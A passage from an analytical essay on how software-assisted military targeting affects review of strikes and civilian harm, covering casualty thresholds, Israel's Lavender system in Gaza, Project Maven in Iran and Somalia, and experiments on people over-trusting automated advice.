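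The Pentagon also told Defense Daily that measuring how well a particular estimating tool reduces civilian casualties is generally impractical, because so many other things affect the outcome. The same difficulty would apply to measuring the effect of a threshold, so it isn't clear how the Pentagon decided that thresholds were ineffective. Larry Lewis, who worked on a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, thinks such measurements are practical, and necessary because forecasts and outcomes differ.

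Removing the term from American doctrine may have changed less than it seems. According to Just Security, the rules of engagement still tie the authority to approve a strike to how many civilian casualties the force will tolerate.

### One strike that kills fifty, or fifty that kill one

The estimate and the threshold apply to one target at a time. If the threshold is 10 expected civilian deaths, a strike expected to kill 50 civilians goes to a more senior commander, but 50 strikes expected to kill one civilian each do not, although the expected total is the same. Proportionality does not account for this total either, because it also compares the harm and advantage of a particular attack.

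How much this matters depends on whether the wrongful deaths come mostly from large strikes or small ones. In a hypothetical campaign, a machine proposes 10 strikes that would each kill 50 civilians and 990 that would each kill one. A tenth of the strikes in each group are errors. Senior reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the strikes they review, while ordinary reviewers catch 30%.

One of the large strike proposals is wrong and has a 20% chance of getting through, so it causes 10 wrongful deaths on average. Of the small strike proposals, 99 are wrong, and about 69 of these get through and kill 69 people. The argument for graded review is correct about each strike, because reviewers are most likely to stop the worst error. But nearly nine in ten of the wrongful deaths come from strikes that never reached a senior reviewer.

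Large strikes still warrant more review than small ones. If an extra hour of review is equally likely to expose an error in a large strike or a small one, it will save far more lives when spent on a strike that would kill 50. A force with few reviewers is therefore right to review the largest strikes first. But a machine can keep adding small strikes. If there were 9,900 of them instead of 990, the wrongful deaths they cause would rise to about 690, without any single forecast crossing the threshold.

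A threshold of zero would close the gap by sending every one of these strikes to the senior commander, since each is expected to cause a death. American forces applied roughly this rule to most Islamic State targets for several years. However, the commander would then have 50 files to read instead of one, and may read them less carefully. Without more people or more time, the rule can therefore provide extra scrutiny for a few strikes or some scrutiny for many, but not both.

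### When the forecast is wrong

A large mistake can also look small in advance. Suppose an old record lists a school as a barracks. The analyst who estimates the damage only has to confirm that someone else has identified the target. If civilians are known to use a military target, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell the analyst to count everyone inside as a civilian unless there is better information. But an analyst who believes the building is just a barracks will count only the civilians around it. The forecast will then leave out the children inside, and it may be zero if the school stands in an open field.

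Suppose one such school has 100 people inside and its file goes to the ordinary reviewers in the invented campaign, who miss 70% of errors. The school then adds 70 expected deaths, as many as all the other small strikes together. Senior reviewers would have reduced the figure to 20, but they never see the file because nothing in it suggests that anyone is in danger.

This kind of error is common. According to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from "target misidentification". *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) cites Lewis, who blamed misidentification for close to half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. Either way, the forecast is least useful for one of the main causes of the deaths it is meant to limit. Reports on the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, describe an error of this type.

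Reviewers have other chances to catch a mislabelled target. American forces must identify a target again before they attack. If nobody can see it directly, the rules may require two kinds of evidence, according to Just Security, such as an intercepted phone call and earlier intelligence about a meeting in the building. Commands should also avoid relying on pictures more than 90 days old, though a commander can extend this limit to 180 days if nothing suggests that the area has changed. These checks may expose the mistake, but they apply equally to targets with low and high forecasts, so the mislabelled school gets none of the extra care that a high expected death toll is supposed to bring.

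A forecast can also be badly wrong when the target is correct. On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft dropped a single bomb of about 250 kilograms on a building in western Mosul, Iraq, to kill two Islamic State snipers on the second floor. The bomb had a delayed fuze, which is commonly used to contain a blast. More than 100 civilians died. Pentagon investigators concluded that the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State. The estimation method leaves out secondary explosions of this kind.

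According to documents that Defense Daily cites, bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were there. The investigating officer wrote that the general would not have approved it if he had known. This supports part of the argument for graded review, because it suggests that a person who sees a high estimate of civilian deaths will refuse, but the general never received such an estimate. The strict rules from before the end of 2016 might not have helped even if they had still applied, because a forecast of zero civilian deaths would have met a threshold of zero.

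### What happens in a larger war

Political leaders and commanders set the threshold and can change it. The American limit went from 30 expected civilian deaths in the invasion of Iraq to zero for most Islamic State targets, and then the United States loosened the rules during the battle for Mosul. Israeli intelligence officers have told journalists that their army accepted far more civilian deaths per strike in Gaza after October 2023 than before. When the threshold rises, fewer strikes reach a senior commander, even though each strike is as deadly as before.

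A military can have a legitimate reason to raise the threshold of expected civilian harm that triggers extra review. Destroying a headquarters may be worth more in a war for national survival than in a distant counter-insurgency, and proportionality then allows more civilian harm. But raising the threshold also removes the extra review from targets chosen by mistake, which offer no military advantage.

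The Just Security article, written by people who know these procedures well, mostly describes practices from counter-insurgency and says that many would be "unworkable" in a major war against an enemy of similar strength. There would be too many attacks, too quickly, and the enemy would interfere with the information that the forecasts need. The law would still apply, but it requires only feasible precautions, and fewer would be feasible.

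Each decision may get less review in a war with more expected harm, which is a problem for the argument that larger harm brings more review. A drone campaign against a few dozen people can leave hours to discuss each strike, as Gersten says his command sometimes had. A war between large armies could kill many more civilians in total and would probably leave less time for each decision.

### Does killing many people still take many people?

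Part of the argument is that large-scale killing needs many participants, any of whom might object. Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, gives a reason to think that this may stop being true. He writes that with guns, aircraft and tanks, the number of deaths rises roughly in line with the number of people involved in causing them. He regards a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets one person kill many others with very little support, and some autonomous weapons might fit that description.

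Aguirre's example is a swarm of tiny drones, each with a camera, a processor and something like a bullet. He assumes mass production could bring the price down to $100 each. If half fail and delivery doubles the cost, each death costs $400, and killing 100,000 people costs $40 million. The drones might fit in one shipping container. He is writing about autonomous weapons that target people, and he explicitly excludes software that identifies targets for human decision-makers.

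A critic replied in the comments that drones at that price could fly only about 100 metres, that most people would be indoors, and that building hundreds of thousands of drones would take a serious industrial effort. The war in Ukraine has weakened the objection about range, since both armies now send cheap explosive drones over many kilometres. It hasn't settled how many people such an attack would need, because most of those drones have each had a pilot. A state could presumably manage the industrial effort, and states have the chains of command that are supposed to provide the review.

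How much protection is lost depends on what the participants were doing. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Bogosian draws on his service in a field artillery unit. An officer decides to ask for fire, sometimes based on other people's intelligence, and an observer may pass on the request. A fire direction centre checks the coordinates for danger to civilians and friendly troops, and then the gun crews carry out the order. Bogosian argues that everyone in this chain does a job without stopping to consider whether the killing is moral, and he thinks the whole process is as impersonal as any machine.

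He is probably right, which weakens the idea that more participants automatically mean more moral judgment. The gun crew cannot see the target, so it has little basis for objecting. But the fire direction centre checks for civilians, and the observer may be able to see them, so removing those two would remove information as well as labour. A headcount therefore overstates the loss from automation if most of the people removed were loading guns, and understates it if they were watching for civilians.

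*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) describes the aim of autonomous weapons developers as taking large numbers of people off the active battlefield. The main benefit is that fewer soldiers die. But a commander who has to persuade only a few technicians may meet less resistance than one who has to persuade thousands of soldiers, even if the weapons work exactly as instructed.

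### Does killing become routine?

Small strikes do not trigger a higher review, and reviewing them may also change the people who do it. Renic and Schwarz compare autonomous weapons with earlier cases in which institutions killed systematically by sorting people into categories and dividing the work among many people. Their cases include colonial wars and Nazi Germany, but they say they do not regard autonomous weapons as morally equivalent to genocide. They are interested in how such systems affect the people inside them.

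Renic and Schwarz borrow an explanation from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who wrote in 1973 about how people lose their inhibitions against violence. Authorization lets people feel that someone higher up has already settled the moral question. Routinization breaks the killing into familiar tasks, so people have to make fewer decisions and concentrate on the details of the task rather than its meaning. Dehumanization makes the victims seem to fall outside ordinary morality. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons strengthen all three, partly because operators tend to treat the machine's output as an authority.

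If routine has this effect, fifty small strikes could be worse than one large one for a reason unrelated to thresholds. Reviewers know that a strike expected to kill 50 people is unusual. The fiftieth strike expected to kill one person resembles the previous forty-nine, so the reviewer may no longer ask a question they would have asked about the first.

Their closest modern example is the American drone programme. Officials first justified it as a way to kill confirmed, top-ranking terrorists, but the standard slipped as strikes became common. One intelligence source said that analysts stopped using the targets' names and called them "selectors", after the phone numbers or other identifiers they were tracking. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy", and that he had to impose reforms. His reforms suggest that leaders can notice a pattern across many small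 strikes, though in this case he noticed it only after it had formed.

This historical interpretation does not measure how much routine lowers a reviewer's catch rate, or show whether it always does. Routine can also protect people. The American estimation method was designed to be simple and repeatable, and it makes a tired analyst ask about nearby civilians on the fiftieth target as well as the first. Renic and Schwarz accept that some standard rules restrain violence. A checklist probably helps if it makes reviewers look for new evidence, and does harm if they start to treat completing it as the whole job.

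### Do larger numbers cause more concern?

The psychologist Paul Slovic has studied a different weakness, in how people respond to numbers of victims. In an experiment published in 1997, he and his colleagues asked people to judge aid programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees by supplying clean water. People valued the programme more when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000, although it would save the same number in both. Slovic uses the term "numbing" for the way each additional life seems to matter less as the total grows. Other experiments found that people gave more money to help one named child than to help large numbers of people described by statistics, though later attempts to repeat that result have had mixed success.

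These were mostly decisions about charity and aid, often hypothetical, and the participants were not officers deciding whether to kill someone. A targeting staff has rules, training and lawyers, which may reduce the effect. We can't reliably infer from a refugee-camp experiment how a general will react to a forecast of 50 deaths rather than 10.

The findings also do not explain why small strikes get less review. If the first death matters most to people, a reviewer who considers each small strike separately should take its one expected victim seriously. Numbing is more relevant to whoever watches the campaign's total, because a rise from 4,000 dead to 4,050 may seem like almost nothing, even though a single strike expected to kill 50 would have gone to a senior commander. Numbing is also a reason to keep a fixed threshold, which the debate about the 2018 removal largely missed. With a threshold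 of ten expected deaths, the rule can still send a strike expected to kill eleven up the chain after the people applying it have stopped being shocked.

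## How the number of targets cuts the time spent on each

Even alert reviewers have limited time in a shift, so when software proposes more targets and the staff stays the same size, each target gets less time. This is mainly a problem for decision-support systems, because a person has to approve every target. The best-known cases are Israel's software in Gaza and the American Maven system in Somalia and Iran.

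### Seconds per decision

The basic relation is simple, since an hour has 3,600 seconds:

**Seconds per decision = reviewers × 3,600 ÷ decisions per hour**

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises in which soldiers find possible targets, work out which are lawful, assign them to firing units and sometimes fire live rounds at practice targets. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff to draw on. Army leaders now hope Maven will help units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets.

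Twenty people have 72,000 seconds between them in an hour, so at that rate each decision would get 72 seconds. Two thousand people could have spent two hours on each. Probasco does not combine the two figures, and the army may not expect such a small cell to reach the goal. But 72 seconds is also a high estimate, because it assumes that all 20 people only review targets and that one person's review is enough. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each had to review every target, each would have 24 seconds per target.

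A reviewer who averages 72 seconds per proposal may spend much longer on each strike they approve. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 proposals are obvious mistakes, such as tractors that the software has marked as tanks, and the reviewer can dismiss each in five seconds. That leaves more than 11 minutes for each of the other 100. In 11 minutes a reviewer can open a recent image and question a colleague, but cannot watch a house for an afternoon to see who lives there.

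### When proposals arrive too fast

Suppose ten reviewers each need ten minutes per target, so together they can review 60 an hour, and the software proposes 100 an hour. The backlog grows by 40 every hour. After ten hours, 400 proposals are waiting, and it will take six hours and 40 minutes for someone to open a new one.

The armed force can accept the delay. This matters little for a bridge, but information about a house or a mobile launcher may be out of date before anyone reviews it. The force can add seven reviewers if it has that many more trained people, but one attraction of the software is that it needs fewer. Or it can cut each review to six minutes, which clears the queue immediately and has no downside that day. Every target still has a person's approval on file, so outsiders will find it hard to notice the change. Commanders could also have the software propose fewer targets,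 but they would lose some of the speed they wanted from it.

Reviewers who run short of time will probably drop the slowest checks, which are often the ones that bring in new evidence. Checking coordinates against a no-strike list takes seconds, but finding a recent image takes minutes, and asking another agency for its opinion can take hours. Without the slower checks, reviewers have to rely on what the software shows them, which may contain the same error as the proposal.

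More targets can therefore lead to more wrongful strikes in two ways, because the software makes more errors and hurried reviewers catch a smaller share of them. In an invented example, software proposes 100 targets, 10% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 2 wrongful strikes go ahead. The software then proposes 1,000 targets with the same error rate, but reviewers have less time and catch only 30% of the errors, so 70 wrongful strikes go ahead, 35 times as many. If reviewers had still caught 80%, the total would have been 20, so most of the increase comes from the weaker review.

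A more accurate machine could make up for this, but its error rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.3% to get back to 2 wrongful strikes with the hurried reviewers. A commander might still prefer the faster process, because it raises the number of correct targets from 90 to 900. The fall in the catch rate from 80% to 30% is a guess, since armed forces do not publish such figures.

### What intelligence officers said about Lavender

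The most detailed public account of rushed review is Abraham's (2024) *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Meyer's (2024) Fortune article, *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, summarised the account and noted that the magazine could not verify it.

The officers said that Lavender's developers trained it on the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, using photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections. The training data also included some civil defence workers, who are not fighters. The software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched the training data, and people with high scores became potential targets. At one point the list of potential targets reportedly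 had as many as 37,000 names.

The officers also said the army knew Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not meet even the army's own criteria. Not everyone on the list died, so this figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

According to an extract in Longreads (2024), officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked a name. One source said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, to make sure that the target was a man.

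That check could catch very few of the errors. If Lavender had marked a woman, the officer would probably have noticed. But a man who used a militant's old phone, or who shared a name or a chat group with one, would have passed the check. Spending an hour checking only the target's sex would have done no better, so the lack of time was only part of the problem.

The short checks also reversed the usual practice of reviewing strikes more closely when they are expected to do more harm. Meyer reports that officers spent only seconds on these names because the list was so long and most of the people on it were unimportant. But the army often bombed them at home, among their families and neighbours. An officer quoted in Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* said the army did this "without hesitation, as a first option". Review seems to have depended on the target's rank, even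 when many civilians were likely to die.

### How many civilian deaths the army accepted

Abraham's sources said the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, later reported a very similar number from a much larger group of sources. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped choose or check targets. They found that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, the military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike.

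For some strikes on senior Hamas leaders, the limit on civilian deaths was more than 100, according to a summary in Common Dreams. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military said that in 2014 it accepted one civilian death for a high-level target. The military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said it had consistently followed the law.

An order of 8 October also allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day. Unlike the American threshold, a daily total limits the combined danger from many small strikes. But it would permit 25 strikes that each endangered 20 people, or 500 that each endangered one, and the limit gives no reason to review any of them more closely.

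Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* says the group documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. That count fits the reported limits, but it cannot show which strikes began with a name from Lavender.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejected much of this account. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it denied using an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. According to UPI (2024), military spokesman Nadav Shoshani added that every target needs the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander.

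Much of the military's denial is compatible with the officers' accounts, because the military was describing its directives and the officers were describing what they did. For example, a target can have two approvals even if the two people took only 20 seconds to give them.

The claim that Lavender makes no predictions is harder to accept. Eight months later, *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, cited three people familiar with the systems who said Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could frequent changes of address or phone number. These sources were also anonymous, but they spoke to a different newspaper and described much the same software.

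### Hurried operators or permissive commanders?

Dwoskin's reporting on the checks is more mixed. In the early days of the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the Israeli "target factory" around the clock. Many of them had to check proposals from Lavender and from the Gospel, a system that mostly proposes buildings and other sites. A check could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite her article in a footnote of *What is Human in Judgment?*, their study of military cadets. They conclude that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". In their view, the way Lavender was used reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted, and therefore Israel's rules of engagement.

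The footnote rightly stresses the commanders' role but dismisses the short checks too easily. Dwoskin also reports that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, as Abraham's sources had said. One soldier told her that poorly trained troops in the army's Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction. Another source said the army halved the intelligence work at the start of the war, which he considered acceptable, but then "sometimes cut all the work". The time spent on each target probably ranged from hours to almost none.

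Still, rough arithmetic supports the view that commanders had a choice. If the 300 soldiers had divided the list, worked eight hours a day and spent an hour on each name, they could have checked all 37,000 in a little over two weeks. The war had lasted 14 months by the time Dwoskin's article appeared. The soldiers had other work, including checking the Gospel's proposals, so it would have taken longer in practice. But at 20 seconds per name, the whole list takes only about 206 hours, less than a day's work for 30 people. A shortage of staff does not explain checks that short, unless commanders also wanted the strikes to begin at once.

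Commanders also decided how much evidence to require. Before the war, the army required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and it reduced this to one at the outset. Someone also had to choose the score above which a person became a target. That choice affects how many names reviewers receive, what share are wrong, and what share of the errors reviewers catch. In an invented example, a high cut-off produces 1,000 names, 5% of them wrong, and reviewers have time to catch 80% of the errors, so 10 get through. A lower cut-off lets in weaker matches and produces 5,000 names, 15% of them wrong. The same reviewers now have time to catch only 40% of the errors, so 450 get through.

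The civilian deaths that commanders accepted in each strike probably mattered even more. Suppose the army bombs 100 men from the list at home, 10 of them wrongly identified, and each strike also kills five civilians. The 10 wrong strikes kill 60 civilians, counting the misidentified men, and the 90 correct strikes kill 450. A reviewer who caught every mistaken identity would save 60 of the 510, because the rules permitted the other deaths. Commanders chose those rules and were partly responsible for the hurry too, so their decisions explain more of the harm than hurried operators do.

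Fast methods also affected forecasts of civilian harm. Dwoskin describes a soldier whose unit had to estimate the harm from bombing about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower to estimate how many people were still in the district, then divided by the number who normally lived there. If the result for a building was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and a commander could decide whether to bomb it. The method missed phones that were switched off and children without phones. It could also miss a building that was still full in a district that most people had left. The soldier said that without AI, the army might have phoned residents to ask whether they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

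The Israeli military told Dwoskin that its tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate. It has not published figures that would let outsiders test that claim.

### How fast was the campaign in Iran?

American forces attacked Iran much faster than they could have before Maven. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the joint American and Israeli campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, including the school in Minab. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts that at ten times what was possible before Maven. O'Connor gives a total of 13,000 after one month, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

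Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets. He may be right, but the number of strikes alone does not prove it. The table below shows how much time 20 reviewers, working around the clock, would have had for each target at several rates of targeting. The figures for Maven's daily capacity come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project. She told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards.

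| Speed | Targets per hour | Time for each with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, average over 38 days | 14 | 84 minutes |
| Iran, first 24 hours | 42 | 29 minutes |
| Maven's capacity with language models | 208 | 6 minutes |
| The army's goal | 1,000 | 72 seconds |

US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, presumably had far more than 20 people on the job. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. On these numbers, the command could have given most targets a serious review.

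Other factors could leave less time for each target. The table counts only targets that American forces struck, but reviewers also had to deal with proposals they rejected. Several people are supposed to review each target. Proposals may also arrive in bursts, especially once the planned list runs out and staff must find new targets during the fighting. Manson says that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding because the steps before the final decision now move so fast.

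Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in a March post that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI can cut processes from hours or days to seconds. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Probasco did her study, quotes the post. Whether this is alarming depends on which processes he meant. Little is lost if software merges radar and satellite data in seconds, but the loss could be serious if the hours had gone into checking whether a building was still in military use.

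A long campaign may also lower the quality of the proposed targets, because armed forces usually strike the clearest and most valuable ones first. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Israel had a similar problem in Gaza, where the army turned to the Gospel after using up the targets that analysts had collected over the years. If the software then has to keep filling the list at the same speed, it will probably propose targets backed by weaker evidence, which need more review.

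### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

The only before-and-after comparison with actual counts comes from Somalia. Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Shabibi worked with Airwars, which has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results.

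| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. Before Maven, there were 0.39 civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths came from a rise in the rate to 0.52 per strike.

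That rise would be expected if more targets meant less care for each, but the evidence is weak. About 9 strikes harmed civilians in the earlier period and a little over 30 in the later one. With so few cases, the change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could easily be due to chance, and a single very deadly strike can shift the number of deaths per strike.

The United States also changed its rules at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement to be nearly certain that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a now-retired general who led American special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that forces could now attack anyone they considered a member of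 the militant group al-Shabaab, even if that person posed no threat to the United States, and that fewer other agencies had to vet a strike first. Shabibi himself notes that lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each, with or without Maven. The new rules took effect nine months before the software arrived, so data from those months could help separate the effects of the rules from those of Maven. If strikes and deaths had already jumped by the autumn of 2017, Maven would be a less likely cause. The published totals combine those nine months with the period before the new rules, so they can't show whether that happened.

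Shabibi accepts that drawing firm conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. He claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that, but so much else was changing that Maven could have had a modest benefit that doesn't show up in them. Palantir, which took over much of the work on Maven after Google left in 2018, replied that the system's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

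Software can add targets that people would have missed. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had not noticed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim of harm. If he was telling the truth, Maven had correctly detected a vehicle but the commander misjudged who was in it. The detection gave the commander another decision to make during the raid, but not the information needed to make it well.

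### Does the software free time for hard cases?

Supporters of targeting software argue that it gives people more time to think. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, an early account of the programme, expected that automatic detection would let operators shift their effort to "more abstract areas". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, which is critical of how Israel used its systems, agrees that they could in theory let analysts decide much more accurately by combining intelligence about a target. Probasco adds that without Maven, soldiers collect data, match weapons to targets and request permission by hand, which leaves room for mistakes.

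Automation could plausibly give analysts more time for judgment, because much of the work in targeting requires none. One former Israeli military leader told Dwoskin that image recognition could compress a week's work into 30 minutes by finding small changes in years of satellite pictures. An analyst who no longer has to look through thousands of pictures of fields could spend the time saved on the few that matter.

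Whether analysts get that time depends on how many more targets their commanders want. Suppose a target takes an hour of staff time, with 50 minutes for gathering and copying information and 10 for judging it. Software cuts the 50 minutes to 5. If the number of targets stays the same, analysts can spend 55 minutes judging each one. If it rises fourfold, they have 15 minutes per target and can still spend 10 on judgment. If it rises tenfold, they have 6 minutes, which leaves 1 for judgment. With the same software, the supporters are therefore right if the number of targets stays the same and the critics if it rises tenfold.

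There is good evidence that the software saves time, but very little that armed forces use that time for harder cases. The 18th Airborne Corps used it to do the same work with far fewer people. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project there, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, according to Probasco. Her study gives no figures on how often the smaller cell caught wrong targets. In Israel, the commander of the signals intelligence unit had written a book arguing that AI would "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in wartime, so he seems to have thought the problem was how long people took.

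The clearest benefit on record is faster warnings. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time it took for intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made crews safer. Similar speed could protect civilians, such as a family entering a building just before a strike, if the military looked for them and sent the warning to someone who could stop the attack. Larry Lewis, the specialist on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for civilian protection features in AI tools, and so do not get them.

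A force that wants to concentrate on the hard cases must first identify them. If it relies on the software's confidence to do so, reviewers will spend their time on blurred images and borderline scores, and may approve with little scrutiny a strike on a former barracks that every database still lists as a barracks. In Israel, senior commanders could not single out the software's recommendations for closer review, because their daily reports did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. A former senior official told Dwoskin he was not sure that the people preparing the reports knew either.

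## What experiments show about trusting the machine too much

Giving reviewers more time helps little if they have stopped checking the machine's advice. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1990s, usually by giving people a task they can do themselves, adding an automated helper that is sometimes wrong, and counting how often they follow its wrong advice. The share they followed ranged from less than a tenth in some experiments to more than half in others. None of the experiments involved a real weapon, and nearly all tested something like a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon.

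### Students who ignored working instruments

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment on trusting machines too much in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated it as a warning about modern cockpits. Skitka gives the details below in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. They also had to watch a map and a set of gauges, and press the right button when the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always right.

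The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). These were omission errors. Both groups had the same instruments, so the aid itself seems to have made people stop looking. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times (65%). Only one student never made this commission error, and nearly a quarter made it every time.

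The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. So a person can doubt a machine in general and still follow its advice in a given moment, perhaps because checking the gauges takes effort while the joystick also needs attention.

Overall, though, students with the aid did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. All of the benefit came from the 88 events on which the aid worked. On the 12 where it failed, students with the aid got fewer than six right, while those without it got nearly all of them right. In targeting, those 12 events would be the wrongful strikes, so a force that measured only overall accuracy could adopt such an aid without noticing that it had weakened the human check.

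Occasional errors are likely to do more harm when software recommends a decision, as the aid in Skitka's experiment did, than when it only organises information, because a recommendation lets people skip reaching their own conclusion.

### A robot that answered at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told participants that they were controlling an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

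The robot told participants that it could make mistakes. Its opinions were random, so it disagreed with them half the time, whether or not they were right. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their answer in 58% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Their initial answers were right 72% of the time, but after a disagreement their final answers were right only 54% of the time. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, participants changed their answer in 67% of those rounds, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

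Making the robot look human made little difference. A life-size robot in the room was no more persuasive than the same robot on a screen, and a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box still changed people's minds in 65% of disagreements. The result is therefore relevant to targeting software, which doesn't look human either.

The participants' deference was more reasoned than these figures suggest. When a person and the robot disagree on a question with only two possible answers, one of them must be right, so anyone who believes the robot is better at the task should switch to its answer every time. People in the second experiment did believe this, rating the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. They had no good grounds for that belief, but they never learned which answers were correct, so nothing corrected it. An analyst who approves air strikes and never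 hears who was in the building is in a similar position.

Participants also showed signs of judgment. They kept their first answer more often when they had been confident in it and when it was correct, and they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues made the task ambiguous on purpose and say that it does not resemble real military procedures. Unlike Skitka's students, who could have checked but mostly didn't, participants had nothing left to check once the symbol was gone from the image.

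### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger test with a task closer to military work. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five examples with feedback.

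Each person then judged ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the picture obscured. In most rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could keep or change their answer. The researchers made the recommendation right or wrong at random. It came from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in training. In the other rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

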